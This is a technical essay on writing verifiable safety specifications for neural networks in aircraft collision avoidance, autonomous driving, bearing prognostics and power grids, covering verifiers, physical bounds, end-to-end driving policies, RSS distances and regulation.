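The best argument for treating data as a specification is that people can inspect it. Gauerhof and colleagues derived 14 requirements for their data from the safety requirements on the detector. For example, the detector must keep working as the camera ages, so the data must include the effects of a scratched lens. When they compared a public dataset with their list, they found no fog, no running pedestrians, nobody with an umbrella or a raincoat, and no people with disabilities. They also couldn't establish whether anyone had checked the bounding boxes. Developers can respond to these findings in ways such as collecting more images or excluding fog from the operational design domain. They can't get a similar list by inspecting a network's parameters.

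The audit is only as precise as the requirements, though, and several of them require a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances or weather without giving a number. A dataset that passes is also still a finite set of examples. If it contains a woman with a pram at 20 metres and at 40 metres, it doesn't specify what the network should do at 30 metres.

A network can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Gauerhof and colleagues have found that complex models may rely too much on particular image features if those features vary too little in the data. If every pedestrian in the training images is on a zebra crossing, the network may partly learn to recognise the stripes. It would do equally well on test images with the same flaw, but miss someone crossing an unmarked road. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* suggests using the training data to close such loopholes.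 Here that would mean adding images of pedestrians away from zebra crossings and of empty crossings, but someone has to think of the loophole first.

Salay and Czarnecki require a specification to have a formally defined meaning and to allow a program to draw conclusions from it. A labelled dataset has a formally defined meaning only for the images it contains, and a guideline in plain English meets neither condition. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) accepts that advanced perception cannot be completely specified. It recommends requiring partial specifications wherever engineers can write them, along with written requirements for the training data and measures of how well the data cover them.

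## Properties taken from physics and domain knowledge

The input condition is much easier to write when a network's inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds, as in the highway network that Cheng and colleagues tested. Engineers can state the condition as inequalities and use the laws of motion to work out which outputs are safe. Cofer (2023) concludes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neural networks could perform even the most safety-critical aircraft functions, but only if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs with known limits, which excludes images.

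### Aircraft on a collision course

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network has five inputs:

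| Input | Symbol | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | ρ | feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft, relative to the own aircraft's heading | θ | radians |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to the own aircraft's heading | ψ | radians |
| Own speed | v₁ | feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | v₂ | feet per second |

The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

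*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of these networks. According to property 3, the system must advise a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960 ⟹ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

According to property 2, "clear of conflict" must not be the worst option if the other aircraft is far away and much slower:

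ρ ≥ 55,948, v₁ ≥ 1145, v₂ ≤ 60 ⟹ "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score

The properties describe how the researchers expected a sensible system to behave. It should avoid unnecessary turns, give consistent advice within each region, and not advise strong turns long before the aircraft reach the same altitude. *Reluplex* gives no calculation linking limits such as 1,500 feet to the risk of a collision.

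Six of the ten properties held for every network tested. Property 1 held for 41 of 45 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four and on property 7. Property 8 failed because a network's output differed from the lookup table's. The researchers planned to fix this by retraining.

Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) later reported at least 23,547 violations in a single network, with the inputs rounded to three decimal places, and if engineers can accept that many, the property was not a safety requirement.

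### Would ten proofs prevent a collision?

Property 3 applies too late to help, although it looks much more like a safety requirement. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, so at equal altitude a network can satisfy property 3 without preventing one.

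An aircraft flying at 980 feet per second has to start a strong turn about 4.4 seconds before it meets the other aircraft to move 500 feet aside. At that point, the two are roughly 8,600 feet apart, so a property derived from the laws of motion would begin at that distance. It would also have to cover several seconds of advice, because a left turn followed by a right turn produces little separation.

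*Reluplex* did not show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved this for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that the ACAS Xu networks still lacked a proof covering every starting position.

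In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed whether a system that uses neural networks to prevent aircraft collisions is safe. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. Starting from every possible near collision, they calculated backwards, one second at a time, which earlier states could have led to it. The system can fail if any of these backward paths reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside its range of 60,760 feet. Otherwise, the rounded system is safe. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed.

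Even under these favourable assumptions, the search found near collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one case, the aircraft is moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the network turns it back. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the other aircraft's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

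Random testing could easily have missed such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, so the proof covers few real drones. It also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say engineers could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

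Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition still included 186 queries about the ten original properties. The queries remain a good test of verifiers, but answering them doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid each other.

### A car in a crosswind

The jump from −180 to 180 degrees arises where a physical quantity becomes a number for the network. Most networks also work best with inputs scaled to a small range, such as 0 to 1, so they receive numbers without units. A proof about a car uses metres, while a verifier works with the scaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. They divide a complete proof into three steps:

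1. If the controller meets a requirement in physical units, the car is safe.
2. If the network has a certain property on its scaled inputs, the controller meets that requirement.
3. The trained network has that property.

Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs, can handle the first step, and neural network verifiers can handle the third, but neither covers the second. Engineers usually write the requirement separately for training, verification and the proof, and judge informally whether the three versions match. With the Vehicle language, they write it once in physical units and a compiler produces all three versions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only existing attempt to support this step in a programming language.

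The worked example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind's speed changes by at most 1 metre per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s₋, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed.

The required bound follows from simple arithmetic. With a perfect sensor and a steady wind, the car moved by s − s₋ in the last step, and it must move by −s in the next one to return to the centre. The ideal change in speed is therefore −s − (s − s₋), or s₋ − 2s. Let r be the difference between the network's output and this ideal:

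r = c + 2s − s₋

The car's next distance from the centre is then at most |r|, plus 1 metre for the change in the wind, plus three times the sensor error, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once. To keep this below 3 metres, |r| must be less than 3 − 1 − 0.75, or 1.25 metres. While the car is on the road, the readings can't exceed 3.25 metres, so the requirement is:

for all s, s₋ between −3.25 and 3.25: |c + 2s − s₋| < 1.25

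The network receives x = (s + 4)/8 and x₋ = (s₋ + 4)/8 instead of s and s₋, so its inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. In these units, the requirement becomes:

2.75 < c + 16x − 8x₋ < 5.25

A road engineer couldn't easily tell whether these numbers are right. Vehicle calculates them automatically and sends two queries to the verifier Marabou, one for each side of the inequality. Daggitt and colleagues then prove in the proof assistant Agda that if the car is on the road at one step, it is still there at the next, so, as with an invariant set, it never leaves the road.

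The network-level property here follows completely from the system-level requirement, and engineers can see how it depends on the hardware. The permitted difference falls to 0.5 metres if the sensor error is 0.5 metres, and to zero if the error is two thirds of a metre, in which case no network could meet the requirement.

The example is so simple that the car doesn't need a neural network, since the formula s₋ − 2s is ideal. The model also lets the car change its sideways speed by up to 11 metres per time step, which a real car may not manage. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario. They add that Agda accepts the verifier's result without checking it, although Vehicle detects whether the network has changed since the proof. They also say the method isn't easy to apply to computer vision.

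### Bearings that only wear out

Physics sometimes determines whether an output should rise or fall, but not its value. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error doesn't immediately endanger a flight.

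Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the requirements for this estimator into mathematical properties. Two of them are *stability* and *monotonicity*. In simplified form, for sensor readings x and x′, where larger values mean more wear:

- **Stability:** if x′ differs from x by at most δ, the estimates differ by at most ε.
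- **Monotonicity:** if every reading in x′ is at least as high as in x, the estimate for x′ is no higher than the estimate for x.

Monotonicity reflects the fact that bearings don't repair themselves. It can also extend a single test result to many other inputs. Suppose the network correctly estimates 100 hours for a worn bearing. If the network is monotonic for all inputs, we know without further tests that it will estimate at most 100 hours for every bearing with more wear in all its readings.

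But to make the calculation manageable, Kirov and colleagues checked the properties only around individual points in the test data, so the estimate could still rise with wear somewhere between those points. They leave it to future work to determine how well the points represent other inputs. In the competition version that Ladner and colleagues describe, the stability queries change readings by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity queries shift them by 5% to 20%.

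As with local robustness, neither property requires the estimate to be correct. A network that outputs 500 hours for every bearing, including one about to fail, is stable and monotonic. The competition therefore also includes "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in a given range when the readings lie in certain ranges. These ranges have to come from experience with real bearings, because the direction of wear doesn't determine them.

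### Balancing a power grid

A conservation law can supply an actual number. The verification competition includes networks for power systems, with 22 to 402 inputs. Suppose that such a network receives the demand in each town and sets the output of each generator. Energy is conserved, so any surplus speeds up the generators' rotors and any shortage slows them down, which changes the grid's frequency. If the rotors store an energy E, an imbalance of P that lasts for t seconds changes the frequency f by approximately:

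Δf = f × P × t / 2E

Take a 50-hertz grid whose rotors store 5,000 megajoules, and suppose that a slower control system corrects any imbalance after 2 seconds. If the frequency may drift by at most 0.2 hertz in that time, the imbalance can be at most 20 megawatts. Ignoring losses in the power lines, the property is:

for all permitted demands: |total generation − total demand| ≤ 20 megawatts

This bound depends on the rest of the grid, just as a pedestrian detector's requirements depend on the car's brakes. If solar panels, which have no rotors, replace half the generators, the stored energy and the permitted imbalance both halve.

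Engineers could also avoid the proof by letting the neural network control every generator except one, which then supplies the remaining demand. They must still show that this last generator has enough capacity to make total generation match demand. They also need separate limits for the power lines, because total generation can match demand while a line built for 300 megawatts carries 400.

Until recently, the competition's file format couldn't express linear relations of this kind, or the comparisons between two runs of the same network that monotonicity requires. Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can express both. The competition has used it for 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks.

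### Plausible pedestrians

Physical knowledge also applies to pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing a *partial specification*, a formal condition that every input-output pair must satisfy, even if it doesn't determine the correct output for each input. One type is a *necessary condition*, which must be true of anything the network classifies as a pedestrian. Their example is a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres). Engineers could add that pedestrians touch the ground and move at no more than 13 metres per second, slightly above the top speed of the fastest sprinters. Checking speed, like checking object persistence, requires at least two frames.

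A network can satisfy all these conditions and still miss a pedestrian. Suppose somebody is standing in a car's path. The network reports a single pedestrian, but its box is around a litter bin on the pavement:

| Condition | What the network reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.4 metres tall | 1.1 metres | Satisfied |
| Touches the ground | The box ends at the pavement | Satisfied |
| No faster than 13 metres per second | Stationary | Satisfied |

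The real pedestrian isn't in the output, so none of the conditions applies to them.

A necessary condition, such as "if the network reports a pedestrian, the object is less than 2.4 metres tall", limits false positives. To limit false negatives, engineers need a *sufficient condition*, such as "if the object has these features, the network must report a pedestrian". For the features, Salay and Czarnecki suggest two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. This condition doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair. Legs and heads are also as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians are, which Salay and Czarnecki call the *grounding problem*.

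Necessary conditions are still useful while the car is driving, because a program can check each output against them. But discarding every pedestrian detection that fails the check would be dangerous. If the system overestimates the distance to a person 1.9 metres tall by 30%, it calculates a height of 2.47 metres and would discard a real pedestrian as too tall.

Salay and Czarnecki describe a safer use of the same condition. When the network has low confidence about what an object is, the car treats it as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The car will then sometimes be cautious around a litter bin, but a low confidence score won't make it ignore a person. The rule doesn't help if no part of the system detects the pedestrian, or if the network confidently classifies the pedestrian as something else.

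Engineers can also change the requirement so that physics can supply a sufficient condition. Salay and Czarnecki point out that for avoiding obstacles, it may be enough to distinguish objects from empty space, and that an ordinary program could do this alongside the network. For example, the program must report an obstacle if at least 20 lidar points lie between 0.3 and 2 metres above the road in the car's lane. This rule needs no definition of a pedestrian, and engineers can use the car's stopping distance to work out how far ahead it must apply.

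The car might then brake for a cloud of exhaust or spray, so the number of points needs testing on real roads. The rule also covers only objects already in the lane. If somebody is about to step off the pavement, the planner still needs the object to be classified as a person, because a person, unlike a litter bin, may start walking.

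## Driving policies trained end to end

Most of the methods described so far need a network output that engineers can compare with the truth, such as a box around a pedestrian. An *end-to-end policy*, a single network trained as a whole to map sensor data to a planned path or control commands, may have no such output. If it never outputs "pedestrian at 30 metres", engineers cannot count its false negatives, limit its consecutive misses or compare boxes with labels.

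The output condition, though, is easier to write for a policy than for a detector. Engineers have to work backwards through the planner and controller to find out which errors a detector may make, but a policy's output is already a movement of the car, so the condition follows directly from the laws of motion. The gently braking car, at 50 km/h and 30 metres from a pedestrian, has 5.9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.42 seconds. A policy in its place must therefore start braking at 4 metres per second squared within 0.42 seconds. The input condition, "images of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead", is as hard to write as before. The steering rules for the Audi network also had input conditions about what an image shows, which is why Cheng and colleagues needed a recogniser network. Falsification still works because it scores the drive and doesn't require bounding boxes.

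### From steering angles to written reasons

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at NVIDIA to steer using images from a single front camera. It had about 250,000 parameters, and its only training signal was the steering angle that human drivers chose during about 72 hours of driving. Nobody labelled lane markings, but the network's early layers learned to respond to the edges of the road. The team could not cleanly separate the layers used for perception from those used for control.

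A network that only copies good driving doesn't learn to recover once it drifts. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added training images that looked as if the car were off course, paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, 98% works out to about one takeover every five minutes.

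*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the designs that followed. Later policies also receive a route command, because an image of a junction doesn't determine whether to turn left or right. Some learn from a teacher program that drives in a simulator and knows the true position of every object. UniAD, from 2023, combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network. Its parts exchange lists of learned numbers instead of finished boxes around objects, and training adjusts every part to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues therefore use "end to end" to describe how a system is trained, even if it has recognisable parts.

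The newest designs add a language model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) produces a path along with a written reason for each decision. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, the language model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links the decision to its causes. A second network then uses the language model's internal values to gradually turn random numbers into a path.

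Engineers could write requirements for the explanation, but the second network can still produce a path that contradicts it, because that network also has access to the internal values for the images. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the path and the explanation more consistent, and reports a 37% improvement. A sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" can help an engineer investigate an incident, but it doesn't establish that the car will slow down. The random numbers can also lead to different paths for the same images, so a safety property has to hold for every random start or with a stated probability.

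### What the companies use

The most detailed public account is *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) from Waymo, whose driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. It describes a model that Waymo trains end to end. The model's parts exchange learned numbers, as in UniAD, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate validation layer in the car then checks each planned path.

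Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, made a similar point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, but it also accepts the burden of the extra layer in its own cars.

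Waymo's and Tesla's cars both run on models trained end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British company Wayve also trains its driving models end to end. Tesla's cars show nearby road users on a screen, but the display doesn't show whether the planned path depends on those objects.

Research models are further from deployment. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's EMMA, which maps camera data directly to paths and objects, had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. NVIDIA presented Alpamayo-R1 as a step towards driverless cars, not as software for a car already on sale. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance systems, has published the best-known argument for separate modules.

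### The argument from test data

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) starts from the amount of driving needed to show that failures are rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. Checking that a car meets this target would take at least 30 billion miles of test driving.

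Their solution is to make an accident depend on several failures at once. Suppose that a car hits another vehicle only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails in one case in a million. Suppose also that the failure of some safeguards makes the failure of another at most c times as likely, with c = 1.1. Then:

P(all three fail) ≤ (1.1 × 10⁻⁶)³ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

Showing with 95% confidence that one safeguard meets this level takes about three million independent examples without a failure. Testing the combination directly would take more than 10¹⁸.

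The 2017 version has three sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems are. If each subsystem has probability p per hour of missing a danger and the same probability of raising a false alarm, the chance of a wrong vote is at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ and c = 1, p can be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each subsystem then needs about 230,000 hours of test data instead of three billion.

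The saving depends almost entirely on c, and the tests are too short to measure it. If two subsystems missed the same dangers 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, the bound on wrong votes would rise to one in a million hours, 1,000 times the target. Yet there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing even one such shared miss in 230,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead rely on the physics of the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras, for instance, while radar has trouble with irrelevant metal objects. These differences are a good reason to expect c to be low, but they don't show how low.

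The argument also supports redundancy more than it supports modules. In an ordinary pipeline, a failure of either the detector or the planner can cause a crash, so their failure probabilities add. With redundant systems, the probabilities multiply because all of them must fail, and this applies equally to an end-to-end policy with an independent backup. Modules make redundancy easier, because three detectors can vote on whether there is a car ahead. Three policies are harder to combine, because they may propose three different safe paths, and averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a path that hits it.

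Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also argue that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples. More recent theory is less extreme, though it concerns models that reason in steps, not cars. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of models, the data needed to learn from fully worked examples doesn't grow with the number of steps. If the examples show only final answers, the data needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where learning the final answer takes no examples, because every possible rule for the steps leads to the same answer. These results don't reduce the amount of test driving needed.

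### What fixed interfaces cost

Defenders of end-to-end training reply that the interfaces between modules cause errors. Guan and colleagues explain that developers often train detectors to improve scores that have little to do with planning, and that a planner can't recover information that earlier modules have discarded. For example, a box around a pedestrian doesn't record that the person is looking at a phone. Bojarski and colleagues expected better performance from a system whose parts all adapt to the final task.

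The experimental evidence is mixed. In *UniTeD* (2026), training perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher than training them separately, but the test used recorded traffic in which other road users don't react to the car. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a closed-loop result, in which the simulated car's actions affect what happens next. On long routes in the simulator CARLA, its policy scored 41.32 points higher than VAD and completed 19.24 points more of the route, without hand-labelled 3D boxes. But VAD is also an end-to-end system, so the comparison doesn't show that such systems drive better than a good modular one.

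*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took. Guan and colleagues warn that a policy can do well on such tests by relying on the car's own speed and direction, with little use of the cameras.

The evidence is therefore stronger for training the parts together than for removing the interfaces. Waymo trains the parts together but keeps the interfaces, and reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

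### A safe distance for the planned path

Even without boxes, engineers can set rules for the path. The best-known ones are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind." For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

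d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at b, while the car in front brakes at B from the start. If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The four terms give 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or 22.8 metres. Other assumptions about the car in front change the answer:

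| Car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 22.8 m |
| Travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 25.3 m |
| Stationary | 34.9 m |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the car behind must brake at b or harder once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars travelling in the same direction don't collide if they follow these rules. The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than B. A very large B would make the rule safer but normal traffic impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set B.

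RSS restricts only the accidents a car causes, which is a weaker requirement than not hitting anyone. A car approaching a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car can hit them without breaking the rules.

The formula also needs the gap and the speed of the car in front. A pure end-to-end policy outputs neither, so another component has to measure them. Suppose a stationary car is 25 metres ahead, but the sensors measure its speed as 50 km/h. The rule then requires a gap of only 22.8 metres and permits the car to continue, although the true safe distance is 34.9 metres. To prevent this, engineers need a limit on speed errors, so they still have to write requirements for perception.

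### Extra outputs

Developers can also train the policy to output detected objects or free space along with its path. Guan and colleagues distinguish extra tasks used only during training from outputs that remain available in the car. Both can improve the policy, but engineers can check only the second kind while the car is driving.

A correct bounding box is weaker evidence of safe driving in a jointly trained network than in a modular system. If a planner receives only bounding boxes, engineers can work out how it will respond to them. In a jointly trained network, the path also depends on internal activations that nobody can interpret, so the network can correctly report a pedestrian and still plan a path that hits that pedestrian.

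This suggests also requiring that, for every image, the planned path keep a safe distance from every object the network reports. The path and the object positions are both network outputs in metres, so nobody has to define which images show a pedestrian, and an ordinary program can check the rule in every frame. But a network that misses a pedestrian and plans a path through them still satisfies the rule, just as an empty list satisfied the formulas for object persistence. The extra outputs therefore still need limits on false negatives, derived and tested like those of any other detector.

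### An independent checker

Waymo's validation layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can override it. Such a checker can be much simpler than the policy because it doesn't have to choose a route, but it still needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the network it is checking, it will approve a path through any pedestrian the network has missed. A checker with its own sensors and detector can catch such errors, but then that detector needs a specification.

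Suppose a policy plans a path into another road user once every 1,000 hours, and the car is allowed at most one such crash every ten million hours. The checker may then let through at most one dangerous path in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the checker must stop about 30,000 dangerous paths without missing any. Collecting that many on the road would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car against the same limit.

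Engineers can produce dangerous paths much faster in a simulator or by drawing them onto recorded drives. The result then depends on whether these situations resemble the ones in which the policy fails. If the policy fails mainly in dense fog, the test needs to include dense fog, because the checker's sensors may also perform worse there. The checker also needs a limit on false alarms.

Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so part of the checker may be learned. A simpler checker could use the previous section's obstacle rule for lidar points, but it would protect against fewer dangers.

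### Training a detector on the consequences of its errors

An intermediate approach keeps the detector separate but trains it on what happens to the car. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) puts a detector called PIX2SEQ into a simulated car with an ordinary controller. The simulator scores each drive on four rules: don't collide, keep the RSS distance (with a response time of zero), don't brake unnecessarily, and keep moving when the road is clear. Collisions at higher speeds count for more. Training then adjusts the detector according to how much its incorrect bounding boxes contributed to violations.

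They compared three versions, trained on the accuracy of the boxes, on the driving rules, or on both. Training took place only in clear weather, and lower violation scores are better:

| Training signal | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Accuracy for objects ahead in the lane, fog | Accuracy for other objects, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box accuracy | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
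| Driving rules | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The driving rules helped most in fog, where they cut the collision score from 303.6 to 47.4. In clear weather, they raised accuracy for objects ahead in the lane from 0.54 to 0.84 but lowered it for other objects from 0.66 to 0.58. This trade is sensible if the rules cover everything that matters, but they count only objects in the car's own lane, so a pedestrian about to step off the pavement does not affect the score.

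The method assumes that the controller breaks no rules when it receives the true positions, so any violations come from perception. Fan and colleagues prove this for their controller under certain conditions, such as no new object entering the lane between two steps. The detector still outputs boxes, so the earlier methods for deriving error limits can still be used. The training makes dangerous errors rarer but does not establish how many the car can tolerate, and the collision score was still above zero for every version.

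### Approval of the whole vehicle

Current regulation largely avoids the question of interfaces because it applies to the vehicle's behaviour. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. If the speed difference is v metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than:

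v/12 + 0.35 seconds

For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. It corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

A team with a modular system can turn these times into limits for its detector and tracker. At ten frames a second, for example, 0.72 seconds is about seven frames. A team with an end-to-end policy can only test whether the car brakes in time. The regulation accepts either design and applies the same track test to both.

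Track tests cover few situations, so approval also involves an audit. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, the source of the indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, combines tests, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, and reports on vehicles in use. The UN's vehicle regulators have drawn up similar but broader rules for automated driving, centred on a safety case. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should trace each requirement on a learned component back to a requirement on the vehicle. If that component does all the driving, the two requirements are almost the same. For example, "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" becomes "output a path that stops if the images show a pedestrian crossing". The manufacturer then has to convince the auditors with evidence from whole drives, because there is no separate detector whose misses it could count.
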